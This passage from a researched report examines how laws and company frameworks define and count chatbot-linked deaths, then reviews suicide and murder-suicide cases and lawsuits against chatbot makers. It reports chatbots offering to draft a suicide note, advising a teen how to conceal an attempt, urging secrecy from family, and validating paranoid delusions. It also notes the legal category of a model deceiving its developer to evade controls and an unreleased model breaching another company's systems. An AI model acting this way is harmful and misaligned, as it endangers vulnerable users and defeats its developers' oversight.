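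An earlier version of the California bill set the threshold higher, at more than 100 deaths, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act also began at 100, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York later amended its law, and the text on the State Senate website now refers to "more than fifty people". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states share one definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York law's effective date as 1 January 2027. A suicide would still not meet the lower threshold, because the deaths must all come from a single incident.

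SB 53's threshold of fifty does not apply to every "critical safety incident" that companies must report. Harm from a catastrophic risk is one kind. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, also counts if it results in a death or bodily injury. So does "loss of control" of a model if it causes a single death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

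SB 53 does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with such laws, uses the phrase to mean the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ChatGPT kept flattering deluded users while OpenAI was trying to stop it. Someone who agrees with them could argue that OpenAI was unable to direct its model reliably, and that a resulting death was therefore reportable. The legislature probably did not mean this, because its findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, but the wording alone does not rule it out.

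SB 53 also has a 24-hour rule for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same rule in New York. The rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it does not require a company to call for help over an ordinary conversation about suicide.

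OpenAI sets itself a much higher threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how it prepares for dangerous capabilities. The framework counts a harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It is a plan for testing models and adding safeguards, not for reporting accidents. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track most closely: the path to severe harm must be plausible, its precursors must be measurable, the harm must be severe, the danger must be new compared with existing tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

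A series of suicides over several years would probably fail the last criterion even if the total reached thousands, because OpenAI would have time to change the product between deaths. This is an inference from the wording, since the criteria do not deal with suicide. The distinction reflects a real difference between the two kinds of harm only if the company learns of the deaths and acts on them.

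OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the legal threshold of more than fifty deaths in one incident. Its examples of "harmful manipulation", one of its risk categories, are influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion, rather than the kind of manipulation the plaintiffs allege against chatbots.

When it published that document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than three months later, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model, and a finding that another model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Neither event concerned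 the safety of people talking to ChatGPT.

### One suicide under six definitions

Suppose a user dies by suicide after months of conversation with a general chatbot built on one of the most advanced models, and everyone agrees the death would not have happened without the chatbot. Because causation is not in dispute, the table shows the effect of the definition alone.

| Definition | Harm required | Does this death count? | Whom must the company tell? |
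|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | It fits the definition, but the duty to report covers only high-risk systems | Normally nobody |
| EU code of practice | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Yes | The AI Office, within ten days of learning of the model's involvement |
| OECD, "serious AI incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Yes | Nobody, as the definition has no legal force |
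| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of a listed kind; one death if it results from stolen weights or loss of control | No, unless it counts as loss of control | Normally nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same definition of catastrophic risk as California's | No, on the same reasoning | Normally nobody |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No | Nobody, as it is a planning document |

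None of the legal duties in the table was in force when Adam Raine died in April 2025, so a company that knew of a death did not have to report it under these rules.

### Should the bar be high?

OpenAI says it wants a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Safety teams and regulators have limited time and staff, and if they had to deal with thousands of uncertain reports about individual users, they might miss the warning signs of an engineered pandemic. The European Commission similarly says it reads the clause on fundamental rights narrowly to avoid a stream of reports that call for no action.

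People can also do more after a single death than after a catastrophe. When a chatbot contributes to one death, its maker can change it, and a court can award damages. Nobody could compensate for an incident that kills a million people, and its lessons would come too late to be useful. OpenAI notes that past deployment is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new ones may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". On this view, the law needs special rules for catastrophes because learning from past incidents cannot work for them, while other laws and the rest of the company's safety work can deal with single deaths.

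The objection, which the May 2026 essay *The Other Half of AI Safety* also makes, is that many single deaths never add up to an "incident". In a hypothetical case, if a chatbot with 1.2 billion users contributed to one death a year for every ten million of them, it would contribute to 120 deaths a year. That is more than twice California's threshold, but because the deaths would happen in separate conversations, the company could truthfully report no catastrophic incident every year.

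SB 53 does not define "single incident", so one could argue that a bad update is one incident and that all the deaths it contributed to should count together. That argument would not help the families much, because the event would still have to be one of the kinds the law lists.

Other safety laws show that counting small harms is feasible. The European regulation on medical devices defines "incident" to include any undesirable side-effect and any mistake in use that a device's design makes likely. A problem with a pacemaker or insulin pump can therefore count as an incident without causing fifty deaths. Frances and Ramos, who compared chatbots with untested drugs, would presumably want a similar rule for chatbots.

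The case for a high bar is convincing for deciding whether to halt a model's training or lock up its weights. It is a much weaker reason to leave harms below the bar uncounted, and the European code shows that a company can have both kinds of duty. A high bar also doesn't settle whether chatbots have a good safety record. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, chatbots in private conversation have a clean record almost automatically, while under the OECD's, one death to which a chatbot contributed is a serious incident.

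### Who collects the cases

Companies' reports to regulators are mostly new and mostly confidential, so the public has relied on journalists, lawyers and volunteers. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the AI safety researcher Sean McGregor started in 2018. People submit published reports, usually news articles, and editors group the reports about one event into a numbered incident.

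Cuthbertson (2025) reports in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* that the database had a record 253 incidents for 2024. Its entries range from the death of a worker crushed by a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany to an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women. The annual total is therefore not a count of deaths or of serious incidents in the European sense, and it is not adjusted for how much people use AI. Mario Herger, a technology researcher whom Cuthbertson interviewed, thinks AI is generally getting safer and that incidents are rising simply because more people use it. McGregor agrees that systems are becoming safer, but adds that people keep finding new uses for them, including malicious ones.

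The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is mostly automated. Its software gathers news articles, groups those that seem to concern the same event, and uses AI to summarize the event and decide whether it is an incident or only a hazard, which could have caused harm but has not. One entry, *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns*, shows how this can go wrong. The headline and summary are mainly about chatbots that helped users plan violent attacks, but the explanation for the label "incident" is about a study in which chatbots gave incorrect medical advice. The software seems to have merged at least two stories and then justified the label with only one of them.

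The OECD marks these passages as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official view. One entry may cover several investigations and any number of users, so the number of entries is not a measure of how many people were harmed.

Both collections start from press reports, and a case reaches the press only if someone close to the dead person discovers the conversations, sees that they matter and is willing to talk about them. Companies also rely partly on the press. OpenAI lists notification by regulators or the press among the ways it detects safety incidents, along with automated monitoring, staff concerns and user feedback. The European code asks signatories to look at police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. A death that the press never reports can therefore be missing from the databases and unknown to the company.

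Complaints to public bodies are another source. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. In one, a woman said ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. Seven is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of users in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, whatever the cause, and it leaves out everyone who did not think of writing to a consumer agency.

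### Private conversations

The basic difficulty is that evidence of a chatbot's part in a death is split between people who are not in contact. The company has the conversation but usually can't tell that the user has died, because it sees only an inactive account, and the family may not know that the conversation took place.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Matthew Raine recalled that friends of his son Adam at first took the news of Adam's death for a prank, and that Adam's parents thought it must have been a mistake or a dare gone wrong. If Raine is right that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages, the company had a warning long before his family did. But a warning is not a record of a death, since most people who write messages like these do not die by suicide.

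The conversation can also be hard to obtain. Senator Cory Booker, in a question to Raine, said that some companies' terms of service treat chat logs as "proprietary data" that nobody may disclose in litigation, and that some force users into private arbitration instead of a public trial. Raine replied that it would have been an outrage if the family had never learned what happened. Families without an unlocked phone or a password may not find out, and if a family settles privately before suing, the public may never hear about the case.

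Information about the lead-up to an incident is often lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal. This is why the European code requires signatories to track relevant information and keep it for at least five years. The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems goes further by requiring providers to tell the authorities before they alter a system in ways that might affect a later investigation, for example by overwriting log files. Without such a rule, a chatbot company that replaced a model after a death could make it impossible to find out how the old one would have behaved.

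Doctors writing in *JMIR Mental Health* (Morrin et al., 2026) call for clinical surveillance in which patients consent to donate their chatbot transcripts and researchers link them to later health outcomes. They point out that people in very different states of mind can write similar things, so transcripts alone are a poor guide to who was in danger. Such a system would include people who were harmed and never sued, but it would miss anyone who died without seeing a doctor or giving consent, unless relatives could consent for them.

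### From death to lawsuit

The deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Juliana Peralta show how long it can take the public to learn of a death's alleged connection with a chatbot. Peralta was a thirteen-year-old in Colorado who had talked with characters on Character.AI, and her parents sued its maker. In each case a lawsuit made the alleged connection widely known, so the date of the lawsuit is used here as a rough date of disclosure.

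| Person | Death | Lawsuit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta | November 2023 | September 2025 | About 22 months |
| Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | October 2024 | Nearly 8 months |
| Adam Raine | April 2025 | August 2025 | About 4½ months |

Peralta was the first of the three young people to die, but her case was the last to become public. By the end of September 2024 two of the three had died, and neither case had reached a court. On 11 April 2025, when Altman told the TED audience that OpenAI was proud of its safety record, only Setzer's case was public, and it concerned another company's product. The third young person died that same day, and that case, which concerned OpenAI's product, became public four and a half months later.

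The delays in the table get shorter, but three cases are far too few to show a trend. Cases may now come to light faster, since parents and lawyers have heard of the earlier ones. The table is also biased, because it cannot include a death that nobody has yet connected with a chatbot, so the longest delays are missing. This bias is worst for recent deaths. Anyone looking in autumn 2025 could find only those deaths from spring 2025 that had come to light within a few months.

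The timing of lawsuits also affects the record. The seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, four of them over suicides, were all filed on one day, according to First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*. A chart of publicly known cases would show a jump that day, although the deaths had happened earlier and separately. For the same reason, a month with no new lawsuits is not evidence of a month without deaths. To tell whether a change to a chatbot made it safer, researchers have to date each case by when the harm happened and wait a long time before treating any month's count as nearly complete.

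### What "no reported incidents" could mean

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A total of zero in the first report would be good news about weapons, stolen models and loss of control, provided that companies reported what they knew, but it would reveal almost nothing about suicides, which companies do not normally have to report. Members of the public may also send reports to the office, but it is only required to include critical safety incidents in its totals, and individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

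In Europe, the absence of published reports means even less. A company could have reported several deaths to the AI Office without the public hearing of them, or reported none because it never found out that any user had died. An outsider cannot tell which happened, and only the AI Office can tell whether a company that knew of a death failed to report it.

In a count based on news reports or an incident database, the date matters as much as the definition. "There have been no reported deaths" covers only harms that had come to light by that date, many of which would have happened months or years earlier. If a death in March 2025 took as long to become public as Juliana Peralta's did, it would still not be public at the start of December 2026.

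## The suicides: what the conversations show and how the companies answer

Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. The family's lawyers choose which messages to quote, but the messages are still better evidence than the commentary around them, because they normally come from the dead person's own account and the company can check them against its records. In a few cases the evidence is an interview with a relative, or excerpts that a relative showed to a reporter.

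Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans free on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.

### Three users of companion chatbots

The first widely reported case was in Belgium. In March 2023 the widow of a man in his thirties told the newspaper La Libre that he had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. He had already become extremely anxious about climate change. In the messages she showed the newspaper, Eliza wrote to him as a jealous lover and spoke of a life together in paradise. The widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. Chai said that after it learned of the death, it added a message pointing suicidal users to help. Only the widow's account and the excerpts she released are public, so outsiders can't tell whether Eliza ever urged him to talk to someone.

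Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months, starting in April 2023, soon after his fourteenth birthday. The Independent reported that, according to his mother's lawsuit, he was withdrawn by May and left his school's basketball team. In November a therapist who didn't know about the chatbot diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and advised less time on social media. His mother told the New York Times that he had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome but no serious mental health problems before this.

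Setzer talked mostly to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. On his last night he wrote that he would come home to her. "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love," the character replied, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. He asked what would happen if he came at once, and the character urged him to. According to the lawsuit, he died seconds later.

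The exchange never mentions death. Taken alone, it is a fictional lover asking a boy to visit. His mother interprets it more darkly because he had previously told the character about suicidal thoughts, so it matters whether the text the model received that night still included those messages.

Accounts of the earlier messages differ. In her Senate testimony, Megan Garcia (2025) said the chatbot never told her son that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person who could help. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that it repeatedly brought the conversation back to suicide. The New York Times, however, reported that the character once told him not to talk that way and said it would not let him hurt himself. *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat*, in The Week, quotes the newspaper calling the character a "judgment-free sounding board". The character seems to have discouraged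 suicide while staying in role, so his disclosure remained part of the role-play.

Juliana Peralta was thirteen and had used Character.AI for about three months when she died in November 2023. Her parents knew of some mild anxiety. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that she had told a character called Hero that she was going to write a suicide letter. Hero told her not to think of solutions like that and said they had to work through it together. According to her parents' complaint, the chatbot never gave her a crisis line or alerted an adult.

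Character.AI has denied in court the allegations over Setzer's death, Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In the company's favour, a notice above every chat reminded users that everything characters say is made up. The company also told reporters that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit. The service lets users do this, so a log can contain words that the model did not produce. But the company made this claim about the sexual messages, not about the last exchange.

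No trial will test these points, because the company has settled with the families. Webb and Clayton (2026), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, quote a spokesperson saying the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on safety and teenagers over the past year. That statement is about the current product and leaves open what the older one did to Setzer and Peralta.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

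Adam Raine's conversations are the best documented of these cases because his parents had access to his account and quoted it at length in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). He started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and the rules for his driving test. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and had no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings, but did not suggest seeing a professional.

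In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT told him that he was not alone and that there was no shame in what he felt. It added that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts because they restore a feeling of control. A counsellor might say some of this too, but would then ask whether he was in danger, which ChatGPT does not do in the quoted reply.

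By March 2025 Adam was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT, according to the complaint. Over the whole period, according to the family's figures reported by Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The number for ChatGPT is hard to interpret because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

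Several exchanges are much harder to read as help. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while it had "seen it all". After a suicide attempt, he asked how to hide the traces, and it told him what to wear. Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

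In his last week, Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT told him he did not owe them his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. It had also answered his questions about methods over several months, and on the last night it answered a practical question about his preparations. The complaint acknowledges that "perfunctory crisis resources" sometimes came with the information, and Matthew Raine told the Senate that hotline messages had popped up while ChatGPT continued the conversation.

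### OpenAI's answer

In its first response, on the day the parents sued, OpenAI partly conceded the point about long conversations. The company said its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become "less reliable in long interactions", according to *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). A RAND Corporation study published the same day is consistent with this. The researchers put thirty questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous. But ChatGPT consistently answered some less direct questions that the lead author considered red flags. The researchers tested only single-turn conversations, so the study did not cover the long ones in which OpenAI said its safeguards could become less reliable.

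Three months later OpenAI filed its defence in court. It called the death a tragedy and said the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI added that he had written that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life and that they ignored him, according to a fuller version of the same report in Claims Journal (2025).

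OpenAI also blamed the conduct of Adam and others. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted on 1001rss, quotes the company on his "failure to heed warnings" and the "failure of others to respond" to obvious distress. The company said he had tried to get around its safeguards. Its terms of use forbade asking for advice on self-harm. OpenAI's filing attributed the harm in whole or part to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", according to text published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

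OpenAI's strongest argument is that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts. If the transcripts confirm this, ChatGPT did not give him the idea of suicide, and his parents' picture of an optimistic son was incomplete. Matthew Raine has said the family had no idea Adam was struggling. But many people live with such thoughts for years, so having them in 2022 or 2023 does not explain why he died in April 2025.

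The parents do not dispute that ChatGPT referred Adam to help, but they say the referrals were inadequate. Even if each of the roughly 100 referrals had answered a different flagged message, nearly three quarters of the 377 flagged messages would have gone without one. This comparison is rough because the two sides may have counted different things. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". As of December 2025, OpenAI did not refer people at risk of suicide to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

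Adam's unanswered cries for help support both sides. They suggest that the people around him missed chances to save him, and the complaint itself says he told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice the signs of an attempt. ChatGPT replied, "I see you." But someone who feels ignored by his family is likely to be more open to a chatbot that offers to take their place.

The arguments about misuse are weaker as an account of what happened. A rule against discussing self-harm may affect who pays damages, but a suicidal sixteen-year-old who talks about suicide is a foreseeable user. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext Adam used to get round its refusals. OpenAI has also said that safety training can degrade in long conversations, so the safeguards could have weakened without any trick on his part.

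In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint had used selective portions of the chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) notes that the family's lawyers had by then shared the teenager's account data with the Washington Post for an analysis. Both sides claim that the whole record supports them. The family's willingness to open most of it suggests that their lawyers don't fear the context OpenAI wants to add, although they may think the worst passages will outweigh it.

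### Two adults

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student in Texas, also began by using ChatGPT for coursework and recipes. According to his family, the conversations became intense after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and he and the chatbot began telling each other "I love you". He died in July 2025. CNN, which reviewed the messages from his last night, reported that ChatGPT told him he was ready and gave him a crisis line only after about four and a half hours. His parents' suit is one of the seven from November 2025. Three of the others concern suicides, including those of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey and of Joshua Enneking, whom the Social Media Victims Law Center also represents.

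Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died in October 2025 after about two months of heavy use of Gemini. He had first used it for shopping, writing and travel plans. According to the lawsuit his father brought against Google in March 2026, he came to believe that Gemini was his wife and that he could join it by dying. His family's lawyers said he had no mental illness but was going through a difficult divorce. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

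Google's answer closely resembles OpenAI's in the Raine case. Even when a company can show that hotline messages appeared, the family can show that the conversation continued afterward. Gavalas's father alleges that the conversation also gave his son the reason to die, which a hotline number does not address.

### Deaths and lawsuits in 2026

Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His case differs from Adam Raine's because his family says he was well. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his father, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, though only the family's lawyers have reported that finding publicly. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and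 questions about faith.

Mathias's conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a mentor, raised dark existential ideas unprompted, and made the deaths of ancient philosophers sound noble when Mathias was already talking about suicide. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT helped him in his last hours to schedule social media posts that would appear after his death.

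The father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, but those are ordinary words in any discussion of ancient ethics. The scheduled posts are much stronger evidence, because a request of that kind is a plain warning. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, which leaves open whether it gave him a helpline number. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) makes a general request that people "reserve judgment" because first filings often leave out important circumstances, and that is reasonable here.

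A Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman on 11 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). The daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to the headline of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

Other recent suits fall outside the pattern. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that in October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive. Her death was not a suicide, and bad medical advice may be unrelated to flattery or attachment. In North Carolina, a couple allege that Gemini "coached" their thirteen-year-old daughter's suicide plot on a laptop from her school, according to Law360's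 *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Their allegation concerns a plot, so it does not belong in a count of deaths.

### When the user's delusion harms someone else

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. In messages that became public, ChatGPT apparently agreed that his fears were justified and suggested ways to test whether she was a spy. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his paranoid delusions and contributed to her murder, according to SpaceDaily's *ChatGPT blamed for US murder-suicide in lawsuit* (2025). Fortune (2025) called the case the first lawsuit to link a chatbot to a homicide.

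Adams never agreed to use a chatbot, accepted no terms and ignored no warnings, so the argument about misuse does not apply to her, whatever its merit in Adam Raine's case. Whether the chatbot contributed to her death is no easier to determine, though, because Soelberg's delusions were about his mother, and people with delusions of persecution sometimes attacked relatives long before chatbots existed.

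Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder, had a breakdown centred on ChatGPT and died in a confrontation with police that he had provoked in order to be killed. His illness almost certainly contributed to his death, but that doesn't rule out the chatbot contributing too.

### How many deaths

The available totals of deaths connected with chatbots count different things. Futurism's *Quadruple It* gives nine publicly reported deaths tied to ChatGPT. That figure comes from press reports and leaves out deaths tied to Chai, Character.AI and Gemini. The article's description of how Adams died also conflicts with the complaint, so its tally may not be careful.

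*The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) counts lawsuits instead, at least ten by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker. They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten people died by suicide. Those numbers match the Setzer, Peralta and Raine cases plus the seven suits of November 2025, so the count apparently leaves out Adams, whose estate sued that December.

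Lawsuits have multiplied since. OpenAI faced about two dozen in July 2026, when lawyers told a judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Focal News reported 33 in the coordinated California proceeding on 1 December. These totals are not counts of deaths, since some plaintiffs are suing over their own psychosis. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued on the same day as Mathias Habib's father, are alive and say they are recovering.

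Database totals are a poor guide to how common these harms are. The OECD's incident monitor counts seven lawsuits and four suicides as a single incident in its entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025). *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, by Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), has 18 cases, but the researchers chose three for each of six conditions, so the total doesn't show how common any condition is.

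Relatives or reporters have publicly linked at least sixteen deaths to a chatbot in cases with some published detail. Twelve people died by suicide: the Belgian man, Setzer, Peralta, Raine, the four in the November 2025 suits, Gavalas, the Canadian woman, Habib, and Sophie, the daughter of the writer Laura Reiley, who had confided in ChatGPT. The other four are Soelberg, Adams, Taylor and the woman with epilepsy. Twelve of the sixteen deaths involve ChatGPT. The number of deaths in which a chatbot made a real difference could be lower, if some of the links are coincidences, or higher, if other families never found the conversations.

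### What a conversation can prove

People often confuse three claims: that a chatbot failed to prevent a death, that it made the death more likely, and that it caused the death, meaning that the person would otherwise have lived. A family can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another.

Chat logs can show almost by themselves that a chatbot failed to prevent a death. If a user states a plan and the chatbot continues the conversation as before, the log contains both the warning and the missed chance. The evidence for such a failure is strong for Raine, and for Shamblin if CNN's account of the last night is right. For Peralta, it depends on her parents' allegation that Hero never gave her a crisis line. But judging a chatbot's failure requires some standard of what it should have done. Doctors and friends sometimes do everything anyone could ask and still fail to prevent a suicide,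 and a chatbot that gives a crisis number and urges the user to call may also have done everything anyone could ask.

Chat logs are evidence that a chatbot made a death more likely only if they contain something that pushed the user towards suicide. Affection and agreement are weak evidence, because a great many users receive them and live. OpenAI's figures on suicidal users imply a very large number of similar conversations, and lawyers see only those that ended in a death. These few cases also can't show how many people chatbots have talked out of suicide.

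Archiwaranguprok and colleagues offer some evidence from outside the courts. They used the 18 cases to write 2,160 scenarios and ran them as simulated conversations with four language models, including GPT-5. A fifth model judged that 37% of the replies made further harm more likely and 53% made it less likely. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the scenarios copied known failures and the fifth model judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation. Still, they suggest that harmful replies also occur outside the passages lawyers picked out, and that the same systems often respond well.

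In Adam Raine's case the logs contain more than affection. He proposed a step that might have led his family to intervene, and ChatGPT argued against it. It also gave him practical information. OpenAI could say he would have found that information elsewhere, but no search engine would have advised him to keep his plans hidden. If the quoted passages are accurate and nothing around them reverses their meaning, ChatGPT more likely than not raised the risk of his death. The evidence is weaker in Setzer's case, because it depends on how he understood "come home", and the character had told him at another time not to hurt himself.

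A chat log cannot show that the user would have lived without the chatbot, because it contains what the user typed but not what was happening at home, at school or in the user's health. Joseph Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist who co-wrote the *Preview*, expects the companies to argue that excessive chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently, much as people have long argued over whether cannabis brings on psychosis. Setzer became withdrawn within weeks of starting to use Character.AI, which could mean that the chatbot harmed him or that he was becoming ill and retreated to it.

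Laura Reiley told the television station WKBW that she thinks ChatGPT's tendency to agree was dangerous for her daughter, Sophie, but that she does not know whether Sophie would have been "more inclined to confide in a person" without it.

The full record of Mathias Habib's conversations could show who raised the subject of death first. If ChatGPT introduced it to a boy with no earlier sign of distress, his case would be better evidence than Raine's that a chatbot can start a crisis as well as deepen one. If Mathias raised it, the two cases would look much alike, and the dispute would again be about how ChatGPT replied.

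## What the lawsuits have established

By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death. A trial over one of these deaths could settle much of the disagreement about what a chatbot wrote and whether that contributed to the death, because both sides would have to produce their evidence and answer questions under oath. Judges had ruled on earlier steps in several cases, and what each ruling establishes depends on the stage the case had reached.

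### The stages of a civil case

A lawsuit in the United States usually passes through the stages below, although the parties can settle at any point.

| Stage | What happens | What it establishes about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out allegations | Nothing yet |
| Motion to dismiss | The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy | Nothing about whether the facts are true |
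| Discovery | Each side hands over documents and questions the other's witnesses | Possibly a great deal, but much of it may stay confidential |
| Summary judgment | The judge asks whether the evidence leaves any important dispute for a jury | Whether one side's evidence is too weak to go further |
| Trial | A jury or judge decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not | A finding, which the loser can appeal |
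| Settlement | The parties agree to end the case, usually for money | Nothing, unless the company admits something |

"More likely than not" is a much lower standard than the one in criminal trials. In a California negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. This is close to asking whether the chatbot contributed.

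When a case is "dismissed with prejudice," the plaintiff cannot sue again on the same claims. The phrase can mislead because a judge may dismiss a case this way after rejecting it, but parties who have settled also request such a dismissal as a final formality.

Judges can also issue emergency orders before the claims in a lawsuit have been proved. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May. Such an order mainly reflects the danger of waiting, and Kahn did not find that ChatGPT had made the man's delusions worse.

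### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's case over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, went further than any other suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. She sued the company and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the First Amendment protects what its characters write. It compared the case to a 1980s suit in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. California's courts rejected that suit.

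In May 2025 Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including those for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Whether an app checks its users' ages is clearly a matter of design, and a character's opinion about death is clearly an idea. A character's habit of declaring love and asking the user to come back is much harder to classify, because the company produces that habit by design but it reaches the user only as words.

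Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, and she called the output "words strung together by an LLM". Her ruling left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbots, and Character Technologies could have raised the argument again with evidence. Other courts may find her reasoning useful but do not have to follow it.

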